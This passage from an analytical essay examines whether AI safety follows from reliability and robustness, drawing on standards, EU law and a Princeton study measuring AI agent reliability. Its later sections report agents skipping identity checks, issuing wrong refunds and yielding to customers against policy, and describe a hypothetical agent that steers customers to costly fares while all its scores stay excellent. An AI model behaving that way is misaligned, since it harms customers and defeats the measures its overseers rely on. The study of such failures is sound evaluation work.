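| Safety as opposed to security (Electropedia; Chang and colleagues) | Security if an attacker caused the leak; otherwise safety, if the risk to the patient is unacceptable | Not security, and safety only under a broad definition | Safety for the model, security for the hospital |

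Whether the leak is a safety problem depends mainly on what counts as harm. Embarrassment alone would not normally count under Guide 51, but a violent former partner might use the information to find the patient. Whether the refund mistake is a safety problem depends on severity. Varshney lets society assign a cost to a set of events as well as to a single one, so the same mistake made with a million customers, costing 40 million euros in total, might exceed his threshold.

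The attack on the hospital raises the question of how far designers are responsible for misuse, which Hansson discusses using the example of bridges. Engineers are traditionally responsible for a bridge's strength, but usually not for someone throwing objects from it at passing ships. Hansson notes that designers can often solve problems that users cannot solve later, which supports giving designers wider responsibility. However, nobody can foresee every misuse. Using a model to write code for attacking computers is easier to foresee than most misuses, so it is harder for the model's developer to use that excuse.

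The attack is also the clearest example of safety not following from reliability. If a reliable model is one that correctly does what its users ask, the code is evidence that the model is reliable but behaviourally unsafe. The developer can avoid this conflict by specifying that the model must refuse such requests. A reliable model would then refuse them, but only because the specification included a safety requirement.

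Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad notion of harm creates the same problem without a malicious request. A camera network that tracks political opponents may recognise faces accurately and keep working in fog, but working better makes it more harmful to the people it tracks.

Under Hansson's and Varshney's definitions, a high reliability figure is not enough for safety, because the evidence for it may be weak. Robustness tests do not remove this uncertainty, because they cover only the disturbances that someone has identified. Developers can therefore make a system safer by learning more about it, even if its behaviour stays the same.

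Of these definitions, Guide 51's best supports the view that safety follows from reliability and robustness, at least for a machine such as the arm. It counts only injury and damage as harm, and an engineer can work out how reliable the camera has to be once someone has decided how much risk to tolerate. Even then, safety follows only if the specification covers every hazard. Steimers and Schneider wrote for occupational safety and used the guide's definition of risk, which made their claim easier to defend. Applying their claim to a chatbot changes the meaning of safety as well as the kind of system.

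## Safety as a requirement stated in its own right

Several widely used frameworks list safety as a separate requirement alongside reliability and robustness. The main argument for listing it separately comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems. Its engineers first decide how much risk to tolerate and then work out how reliable the parts have to be.

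### Where the frameworks put safety

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) combine safety with technical robustness in one of their seven requirements. According to PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection, one part of this requirement is "a fallback plan and general safety", alongside parts on security, accuracy and reliability. Safety therefore appears in the names of both the requirement and one of its parts. Under a fallback plan, a system might respond to a problem by switching to another procedure or asking a human operator before it continues.

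The group does not seem to have thought reliability was enough. In a passage that PANELFIT quotes, it wanted systems to "reliably behave as intended" and also to prevent unacceptable harm. If reliable behaviour always prevented such harm, the second demand would be unnecessary. But the group also wrote that the only way to minimise unintentional harm is for systems to be safe, accurate, reliable and reproducible. In that sentence safety is one of several ways to avoid harm, and the word seems to mean little more than having a fallback plan.

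This joint requirement is still in use. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adopt the seven requirements unchanged. They also note that the 2024 version of the OECD's AI principles groups robustness, security and safety under one principle.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead lists "safe" as its own entry among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST took the definition from the ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness: a system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

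Unlike Guide 51, this definition does not mention tolerable risk. Read literally, it would rule out the robot arm, because a moving arm always puts the people near it in some danger. But NIST advises organisations to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death, which implies that they may treat smaller risks more lightly. Like the definition of reliability, this one covers only defined conditions, so a system could satisfy it and still injure the kneeling technician.

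In NIST's diagram of the characteristics of trustworthiness, "valid and reliable" is the base on which the others rest. NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness and discusses robustness under the same heading. A system can therefore be valid, reliable and robust and still fall short on safety. Some of the measures NIST recommends for safety show how this could happen, including clear information for the organisations that deploy a system, responsible decisions by its users, and the ability to shut it down. Clearer instructions, for example, can prevent an injury without making the system any more reliable.

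However, NIST includes part of safety in its account of robustness, because it expects a robust system to minimise potential harm to people when operating in an unexpected setting.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and had not finished by August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these instructions concerns the definition of safety.

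For software in general, the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 added safety to the top level of its quality model, alongside reliability and security. An assessor who applies the whole model now has to consider a product's safety even if its reliability figures are excellent.

### Health and safety in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, but does not separately require them to be safe. But the Act as a whole aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to all three. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, studied the original proposal for the Act and concluded that its idea of trustworthiness was "fundamentally about risk management".

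Safety also helps determine which systems must comply with Article 15. Urquhart and colleagues describe one way an AI system could qualify as high-risk under the proposal. The system had to be a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product or component had to need a third-party assessment. Which systems qualified this way therefore depended heavily on the meaning of "safety component".

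The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition because lawmakers decided it was too unclear and might make too many systems high-risk. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A system does not qualify if it only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience. Being part of a regulated product is also not enough on its own.

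The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary, advises providers to check whether their systems still count as safety components. The narrower definition applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The arm's camera clearly has a safety function, because its purpose is to stop the arm before it hits someone. Suppose a second network plans the arm's movements to save time. As the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the exemption, functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically face the high-risk rules if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. The planning network's purpose is performance, but it does not meet that condition, because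 a mistake could swing the arm into an aisle where people walk.

Lawmakers first pick out components by considering possible harm, looking either at a component's purpose or at the effects of its failure. They then require those components to be accurate and robust.

For the robot arm, the amendment also changes which law contains those demands. It leaves AI in machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements that protect people to a standard consistent with the AI Act. Elsewhere, the Act still applies alongside product law. According to the recitals, its requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias, poor robustness and attacks, while product law covers the rest. Steimers and Schneider's list similarly covers the AI-specific part of a wider risk assessment.

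### From the hazard to the reliability target

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people, such as the system that stops the robot arm. An engineer who follows it first identifies the hazards and estimates how much harm each would cause without protection. The engineer then compares this with the risk that the people responsible will tolerate. If the risk is too high and an electronic system is to reduce it, the engineer specifies a safety function, such as stopping the arm before it reaches a person. The engineer works out how often that function may fail only after specifying it.

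Some invented figures show how this works for the arm. As before, a worker steps within reach 20 times per shift and gets out of the way in half of the cases in which the arm fails to stop. Suppose also that one collision in ten breaks a bone. If the safety function fails in a proportion p of approaches, the expected number of broken bones per shift is

20 × p × 1/2 × 1/10 = p.

Without any protection, p is 1, so the arm would break one bone per shift. Suppose the factory decides to tolerate one broken bone in a million shifts. The safety function must then fail in no more than one approach in a million. An arm that runs day and night works about 1,000 shifts a year, so it would break a bone about once in 1,000 years, and a company with 1,000 such arms could expect one broken bone a year.

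Several parts have to work for the arm to stop. If the engineer allows the controller and the brake one failure each in ten million approaches, the camera and its network may miss

1/1,000,000 − 2/10,000,000 = 8/10,000,000,

or one approach in 1.25 million. The camera in the earlier example missed one in 10,000, which is 125 times too many.

IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act more than once a year, level 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. With 20 approaches in an eight-hour shift, one failure in a million approaches is one in 400,000 hours, which falls within level 1. Only dangerous failures count towards this limit. A camera that stops the arm when nobody is there fails to meet its specification, but it does not leave anyone unprotected.

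These figures fit neural networks badly because the standard's calculations deal with random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For design faults, including software faults, the standard prescribes methods of development and checking, which become more demanding at higher levels. A network that overlooks people in dark overalls has something closer to a design fault.

The reliability target also depends on what else the factory does. If the arm moves slowly enough that only one collision in 100 breaks a bone, the safety function can fail ten times as often. A fence that cuts approaches from 20 to 2 per shift allows the failure rate per approach to be ten times higher again. Together, these changes lower the target to one failure in 10,000 approaches, roughly what the original camera achieved, so the factory could meet its safety requirement without buying a better one.

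The hazard also helps determine what the camera must detect. An engineer who asks who could be hit will include the kneeling technician, whom the written specification left out.

Steimers and Schneider's claim can still be true of how a factory makes the arm safe, because safety results from building a reliable camera, controller and brake. But to decide how reliable those parts must be, people start with the tolerable risk.

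Safety can be left off the list of requirements as long as the analysis is complete and nothing changes. A system will then be safe enough if it meets the numerical limits in the contract, such as no more than one miss in 1.25 million approaches and similar limits for the controller and the brake. But if the factory later speeds up the arm or moves the parts bin, those limits may no longer be strict enough. Someone has to go back to the tolerable risk to find out, because the contract contains only the limits.

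### Does a separate entry count the same thing twice?

One objection is that safety overlaps with the other entries. If dust blocks the camera's view and the arm hits a worker, an assessor could record a lack of both robustness and safety for a single problem. The overlap can be hard to avoid. The *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) interpreted robustness as dealing adequately with both errors and attacks, and labelled the first "safety" and the second "security". On that reading, an entry for robustness already includes safety.

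Counting the same property twice distorts a comparison if assessors add up scores. Suppose one camera scores 9 out of 10 for reliability and 5 for robustness, while another scores 6 and 9. The second has the higher average, 7.5 against 7. If the assessor adds a safety score that repeats the reliability score, the first camera's average rises to about 7.7 and the second's falls to 7, so the ranking reverses without any new information about either camera.

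The problem disappears if safety is a limit that a system must meet rather than a score. If a limit on injuries turns out to be redundant, the only consequence is one extra check. NIST's approach is closer to this than to adding scores, since it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic.

In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and organised the field around six requirements, including one for robustness and accuracy but none for safety. They called safety and several other qualities "overarching aspects that underpin the six other requirements" and strongly recommended a commitment to them. They defined each of the six requirements and explained how to achieve and evaluate it, but they did not do this for safety. A developer who followed the survey closely would have to look elsewhere to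 find out how to evaluate safety.

Another reason to think safety is a separate requirement is that a product can work as intended and still harm people. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compared four frameworks for managing AI risk and distinguished approaches that aim to make products work as expected, such as ISO/IEC 23894, from approaches that assess the harm products can do to people. He noted that the two may need different methods. A company might sell a technically sound, profitable system that makes some of its users addicted, and checks on whether the system works as intended could miss this.

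The objection is much stronger against a list of causes, such as Steimers and Schneider's, because a lack of safety is an outcome. Leone de Castris's table puts causes and outcomes in separate columns. It lists "lack of reliability and robustness" as a source of risk and "damage to health and safety" as a hazard that various sources can lead to. This is a good reason to leave safety off a list of causes, but not off a list of requirements.

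### Can anyone test for safety?

A more practical objection is that engineers can test the parts of a system but not its safety. They can photograph people in a dusty hall and count how many the camera detects, or time the brake. But they can't let the arm hit workers to measure how often it breaks a bone. Kowald and colleagues note that technical requirements such as robustness may rely on established metrics and test procedures, such as those for a model's accuracy.

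Checklists that do name safety can be vague about it. PANELFIT's *Checklist* has an item under "fallback plan and general safety" on whether those responsible "put any process in place to measure and assess risks and safety". An organisation could tick this item after a single meeting. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. That makes sense for a framework that covers every kind of AI, but it leaves developers without a number to aim for.

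The derivation for the robot arm partly answers this objection, because it turns a requirement that nobody can test directly into several that engineers can at least try to test. It also sets a pass mark for those tests, which depends on how the component is used. Tests may confirm a supplier's claim that its camera detects 99.9% of people, and that might be adequate for switching on the lights when someone enters a room. In the earlier calculation, though, a camera that misses one approach in 1,000 would lead to about one broken bone in 1,000 shifts, or one a year for each arm.

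Demanding targets are also hard to test on individual components. If a camera misses a proportion q of approaches, its probability of detecting all n independent test approaches is (1 − q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that q is at most 8 in 10 million, testers need enough approaches to bring this probability down to 5% when q is 8 in 10 million. That requires about 3.7 million approaches without a miss. At 20 approaches per shift and 1,000 shifts a year, one arm would need about 187 years to complete them.

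Knowing the safety requirement can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the factory adds a pressure-sensitive mat that also stops the arm and misses one person in 1,000. If the mat and the camera fail independently, the camera could miss up to one approach in 1,250 and the factory would still meet the requirement. About 3,700 approaches without a miss would then be enough testing, which would take about 187 shifts instead of 187 years. The factory would still need evidence that the failures are independent, for example that a power cut would not disable both devices. Someone told only to make the camera reliable would have no reason to think of adding the mat.

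Engineers can also gather some evidence about the whole system by pushing a dummy towards the arm, simulating rare situations and recording near misses once the arm is in use. NIST recommends simulation, testing in the intended setting and real-time monitoring.

But some of the numbers in the derivation are still guesses. The calculation assumed that half of the workers get out of the way when the arm fails to stop, which a factory could not responsibly test with real people and a fast arm. If only one worker in ten gets away, the expected number of broken bones per shift is 20 × p × 9/10 × 1/10 = 1.8p, so the safety function may fail only about once in 1.8 million approaches. The camera could then pass every test against the old target while the arm still broke more bones than the factory tolerates. The same can happen if the engineer has overlooked a hazard, because no test will cover it.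 Testing the parts against derived targets is therefore useful evidence of safety, but how useful depends on the quality of the analysis that produced the targets.

Developers of general-purpose AI often cannot begin such a calculation because they do not know how many people will ask a model for something dangerous, or how often its answer would lead to an injury. Lawmakers can still start from the harm and require measures against it. For example, the Digital Omnibus bans providers from placing on the market AI systems intended to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

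The European Parliament and Council name precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider can measure how often its filters fail, but the recitals do not specify how low that rate must be.

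## Safety as one part of reliability or dependability

Computer engineers often treat safety and reliability as parts of dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out a widely used taxonomy, defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It divides dependability into reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), availability (readiness for correct service), integrity (the absence of improper changes to the system) and maintainability (the ability to be repaired and modified). A system may need some of these and not others. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs has to be available, but few users need it to be safe in this sense.

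Robustness is not on that list because they treat it as a secondary attribute, meaning dependability with respect to faults outside the system. By this definition, a robust arm must avoid catastrophic consequences when dust or a power surge disturbs it, so robustness includes part of safety.

Rushby (1993) writes in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of approaches to critical computer systems, that people adopted the word "dependability" to avoid the specialised meanings that "reliability" had acquired. The concept is still influential. Urquhart and colleagues found that the High-Level Expert Group's notion of robust AI closely matches that of dependable computing.

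### Faults, failures and their severity

Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault causes an error in the system's internal state, and the error becomes a failure if it reaches the service that users receive. In the robot arm, the fault might be the network's difficulty detecting workers in dark overalls. The error would be an incorrect "nobody there" in the controller's memory, and the failure would be that the arm keeps moving when it should have stopped. If the next image corrects the error before the worker comes within reach, no failure occurs.

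They also grade failures by their consequences. In a minor failure, the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater, or so much greater that the two cannot be compared. A needless stop that loses the factory a minute of production is minor, while a blow to a worker's head is catastrophic. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent.

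Tying severity to benefit can make identical injuries differ in severity, which is odd. If two identical robot arms each broke a worker's wrist, one while packing chocolates and the other while assembling heart valves, the second injury might count as less serious because that arm's normal work is worth more. Rushby notes that other uses of "safety" consider only how serious the consequences are. He thinks engineers can solve this problem by adopting a more standard definition, such as avoiding unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm.

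### Why safety is at least as high as reliability

In an earlier research report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell called safety "an extension of reliability". They grouped correct service and harmless failures into a single "safe state" and measured safety by how long a system stays in it. By this definition, safety is reliability with respect to catastrophic failures only.

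This makes it possible to compare the two as probabilities. Let T be the time of the first failure and C the time of the first catastrophic failure. Reliability R(t) is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t, and safety S(t) is the probability that no catastrophic failure has. Every catastrophic failure is also a failure, so C can never come before T. It follows that

S(t) = P(C > t) ≥ P(T > t) = R(t).

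This holds whether or not the failure rate is constant. The earlier example used a constant rate of 0.001 failures per hour, which gave a reliability of about 0.905 over 100 hours. Suppose that 2% of those failures are catastrophic, and that the system goes back to work after each harmless one. The rate of catastrophic failures is then 0.00002 per hour, and

S(100) = exp(−0.00002 × 100) = exp(−0.002) ≈ 0.998.

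Of 1,000 such systems, about 95 would fail at least once in 100 hours, but only about 2 would fail catastrophically.

Reliability therefore sets a minimum for safety, though often a low one. Someone who knows only that R is 0.905 can conclude that S is at least 0.905, but an S that low would be alarming for a machine that works beside people. To guarantee an S of 0.998 through reliability alone, the maker would have to cut failures of every kind to a fiftieth of their present rate. An engineer who treats safety as a separate attribute can concentrate on the 2% of failures that hurt people.

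Reliability and safety sometimes move in opposite directions. Suppose the maker changes the controller so that it stops the arm whenever the camera's output is uncertain. Needless stops double the failure rate to 0.002 per hour, but only one failure in 1,000 now injures anyone. Reliability over 100 hours falls to about 0.819, while safety rises to about 0.9998. Avižienis and colleagues say that availability and safety can conflict, so designers have to make trade-offs.

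Rushby gives a software example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A nuclear reactor's protection program checks several measurements and marks each one as "tripped" if it is beyond its limit. Certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. The obvious design starts with every measurement untripped, so if the program stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous reading. A safer design starts with all of them tripped and clears each one only after checking it. If this program stalls, the reactor may shut down for no reason, which makes the plant unreliable but not unsafe.

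All these figures depend on estimating the rate of catastrophic failures. Avižienis and colleagues warned that experts considered such estimates unfeasible or meaningless for some purposes, including safety with respect to accidental development faults. A neural network's blind spots are more like development faults than like a worn brake, so S(t) for the arm's network is easier to define than to measure.

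### Harm without a failure

The inequality also depends on the assumption that catastrophic harm comes only through failures. Suppose the arm also seriously injures people while doing everything its written specification demands, as it might with the kneeling technician, at a rate of 0.002 injuries per hour. Then

S(100) = exp(−(0.00002 + 0.002) × 100) = exp(−0.202) ≈ 0.817.

Reliability measured against the written specification is still 0.905, so safety is now lower than reliability. Of 1,000 arms, about 183 would seriously injure someone within 100 hours, but only about 95 would fail by the specification.

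Safety drops below reliability when harm without failure becomes more common than harmless failure, which occurs here 0.00098 times per hour. Beyond that point, making the system more reliable improves safety very little. If the maker of this arm eliminated every failure, S would rise only from 0.817 to exp(−0.2), or about 0.819.

Rushby reports an objection to this whole approach. If failure means departing from what the system is required to do, the possibility that a system works correctly but is still unsafe is "simply not admitted". Yet Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that most accidents come from poor foresight in design and from wrong or incomplete requirements.

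Rushby also replies that some requirements are real even though nobody has written them down, and that people may recognise them only with hindsight. Avižienis and colleagues likewise judge failure by the intended specification, not the written one, and accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

On this view, the technician's injury is a failure after all. The total failure rate becomes 0.003 per hour, and

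R(100) = exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.741.

Safety is still 0.817, so it is again higher than reliability. The arm injures as many people as before, and only the number of failures has changed.

This reply keeps the inequality true but makes it less useful. Before the first accident, an engineer who tested the arm against its written specification would have reported a reliability of 0.905, because no test covered kneeling people. If every serious harm counts as a failure by definition, the inequality cannot show that ordinary reliability work will prevent harm. Someone still has to identify how the arm could harm people and add those harms to the specification.

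Avižienis and colleagues say that a specification may demand safeguards against particular dangerous conditions, and that it is especially important for safety to check that a system cannot do more than its specification allows. Under their taxonomy, a factory can therefore treat safety as part of dependability and still write a separate safety requirement.

Rushby also worried that engineers in the dependability tradition, if they suspect that the requirements are wrong, tend to look for better ways of collecting and writing requirements, when methods that deal directly with safety might work better. He described dependability as trying to maximise how well a system works and safety engineering as trying to minimise how badly it can fail, though he admitted that this summary came close to caricature. He thought the first approach natural for flight control, where there is no safe alternative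 to normal service, and the second attractive for weapons, where there is a specific event to prevent. The robot arm is more like the weapon, since it can usually just stop.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton study, takes this position further by treating safety as part of reliability. It argues that average success rates reveal too little about AI agents. Two agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, but one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails at random. One agent's failures may also do more harm, such as permanently deleting documents rather than misplacing a file.

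They studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making assess reliability, and derived four dimensions with twelve measures in all. The table gives the main measure for each dimension, with invented examples.

| Dimension | What it asks | Main measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed | 3 successes in 5 runs give 0.04 |
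| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, up to a maximum of 1 | 45% instead of 60% gives 0.75 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0 | 90% confidence in a failed task gives 0.19 |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity | Violations in 10% of tasks with average severity 0.5 give 0.95 |

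The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

The researchers designed these measures to be independent of ability, so an agent can score high on them without doing its job. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks for consistent results. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks whatever the conditions gets full marks for robustness, like the camera that finds 60% of people in both dust and clear air.

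Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165-task validation split of GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as finding information on the web and working with files. The second came from τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

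Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. The team also reworded each task five ways, changed the formats of the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

To measure safety, they had a language model check the records for broken rules. On τ-bench, the agent was not allowed to make unauthorised changes, charge or refund the wrong amount, skip identity checks or let customers talk it out of the airline's policies. Each violation received a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in a task counted. The safety score is

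1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where the last term is the average severity among tasks with a violation. Multiplying probability by severity follows the classical definition of risk, so the score is close to Guide 51's idea of risk without a limit on how much is tolerable.

Rabanser and colleagues describe safety as limited harm when failures occur, but their formula also counts violations in successful tasks. In one of their examples, a caller gives a booking reference without being asked, and the agent changes the booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller owns the booking, so no harm results. Skipping the check still counts as a violation because someone who guessed a reference could change another person's booking the same way.

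Whether the skipped check counts as a failure depends on the definition. If failing means not completing the task, the agent broke a safety rule without failing, and safety can be lower than the success rate. Pan and colleagues, who build on the Princeton study, define failure more broadly to include policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. Under their definition, the skipped check would be a failure even though the caller got what he wanted. But the definition covers only conduct that somebody has thought to prohibit.

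### Why the overall score leaves safety out

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability as the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them.

Suppose one agent scores 0.8 on each of those three dimensions but commits a violation of the highest severity in one task out of ten, which gives it a safety score of 0.9. Another scores 0.75 on all three and never commits a violation. If the overall score included safety, the first agent would get 0.825 and the second about 0.813, so the agent that regularly does serious damage would look more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

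An average can hide the same problem within the safety score itself. Suppose agent A commits violations in 1% of tasks, all with severity 1, while agent B commits them in 4% of tasks, all with severity 0.25. Their scores are

A: 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99,

B: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

In 10,000 tasks, A would commit 100 serious violations, such as exposing customers' private data, and B would commit 400 minor ones. Most airlines would probably prefer B. The difference appears only in the separate figures for frequency and severity, which the Princeton team also reports.

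The tie depends on the severity weights, which count one serious violation as equal to four small ones. In the 2004 taxonomy, the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a minor failure is about equal to that benefit. If B's violations had a severity of 0.001 instead of 0.25, B would score 0.99996 and A would still score 0.99. The choice of weights is therefore partly a judgement about how much harm to tolerate.

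Leaving safety out of the overall reliability score also has a drawback. The scheme counts safety as a dimension of reliability, but someone who reads only the overall score learns nothing about it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the score is incomplete, and they plan to look for a sound way to include safety.

### What the tests found

Recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most capable model from each company had the best record. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and they tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

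The other results were mixed. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better on average, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks they had got wrong from those they had got right. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability, excluding safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

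Safety therefore improved without a matching improvement in consistency, which is some evidence that safety does not simply follow from the other dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically for safety, though they could not confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. But the models also became more accurate over the same period, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A model that is better at arithmetic will break that rule less often even if its developer did nothing to improve safety.

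The study's safety results also have limits. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of turning the models into agents for each, and the language model that judged violations can make mistakes. On τ-bench, each model made only 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. If an agent committed a serious violation in 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing none in 130 would be 0.99^130, or about 27%. Attempts at the same task are probably not independent, so the real chance of missing the problem may be higher.

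Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on the harm an agent does in operation. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that conflict with what its user wants. For example, a booking agent might always steer customers to the most expensive suitable fare. If it did this under all conditions and without breaking any of the listed rules, all four of its scores could be excellent.

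### Reliability or dependability?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues compare their scheme with classical reliability engineering, which requires engineers to know what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will occur, and under which conditions a reliability claim holds. They argue that nobody can yet specify these for AI agents, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route and may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not anticipate. They therefore present their measures as a working method for comparing agents, not as a new definition of reliability.

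They also acknowledge that their scheme overlaps with the dependability taxonomy. Consistency and robustness correspond to classical reliability, and safety corresponds to the taxonomy's attribute of the same name. Predictability concerns an agent's awareness of how likely it is to fail. They leave out availability and maintainability because these depend mostly on the computers and software that run the agent. They call the whole scheme "reliability" partly because they think "dependability" would draw attention to these excluded attributes. They also say that safety-critical standards use "reliability" for the kind of behaviour they study.

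The Princeton team treats safety as part of reliability and Avižienis and colleagues list it alongside reliability, but both define it separately, so the two schemes differ less than their headings suggest. The different uses of "reliability" can still mislead a buyer. If a supplier says that its booking agent is 99% reliable and means that it completes 99% of tasks, a buyer who has read the Princeton study might wrongly assume that the figure also accounts for identity checks the agent skipped in those tasks.

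## The argument that safety results from reliability and robustness

Steimers and Schneider gave no argument for their remark that safety is a result of a reliable and robust system. They came closest in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* when they introduced the technical half of their list. They wrote that these risk sources can influence a system's reliability and robustness, "and thus have a direct influence on the safety of the system". Four premises would justify that "thus". They are a reconstruction, since Steimers and Schneider did not state them:

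1. A system harms people only when it fails.
2. The specification covers every hazard.
3. Reliability and robustness together cover all conditions of use.
4. The properties that make a system reliable and robust add up without conflict.

A system that is both reliable and robust meets its specification wherever people use it. If the specification requires protection against every hazard, the system never fails to provide that protection, so it never harms anyone. The premise about conflict matters because Steimers and Schneider thought that reliability and robustness themselves result from many smaller requirements. If meeting one of these makes another harder to meet, developers cannot expect to make a system safe just by meeting them one at a time.

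The premise that harm comes only through failure is open to counterexamples, because a machine may injure someone while working as specified. Even if that premise is true, the argument still depends on its other three premises.

The argument also requires an estimate of how often a system fails. Every real system fails sometimes, and Guide 51 requires only that risk be tolerable, so a realistic version of the argument is about systems that fail rarely enough to meet that standard.

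### Adding up error rates

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, worked out how to make such an estimate for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the model is wrong in each cell, and weight each error rate by how often the system meets inputs from that cell. The weights come from the operational profile, the probabilities with which a system meets each kind of input in use. If pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate there, the probability of an error on the next input is

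λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ.

Suppose a driverless cart carries parts across a factory yard, and its camera has to detect people in its path. The table has only three cells, and its figures are invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Rain at night | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

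The camera misses about one person in 1,300. Rain at night accounts for only 1% of encounters but about 65% of the misses.

Now suppose the factory adds a night shift in a wet autumn. The share of encounters in night rain rises to 0.10, and the share by day falls to 0.81. The total becomes

0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0053,

almost seven times as high, although the model has not changed. If misses are independent, the chance of 1,000 encounters without a miss falls from about 46% to about 0.5%. The cart's maker could not have prevented this by describing the camera accurately, because the new figure results from the factory's schedule and the weather.

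In practice, Dong and colleagues use cells much smaller than "dusk", so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. They then generate variations of an input within the cell and count how many the model gets wrong. This is a robustness test, since it measures whether small variations change the model's answer. The weighting then combines the results of many such tests into one reliability figure.

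Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but unreliable, so the tester must compare the model's answers with the right one.

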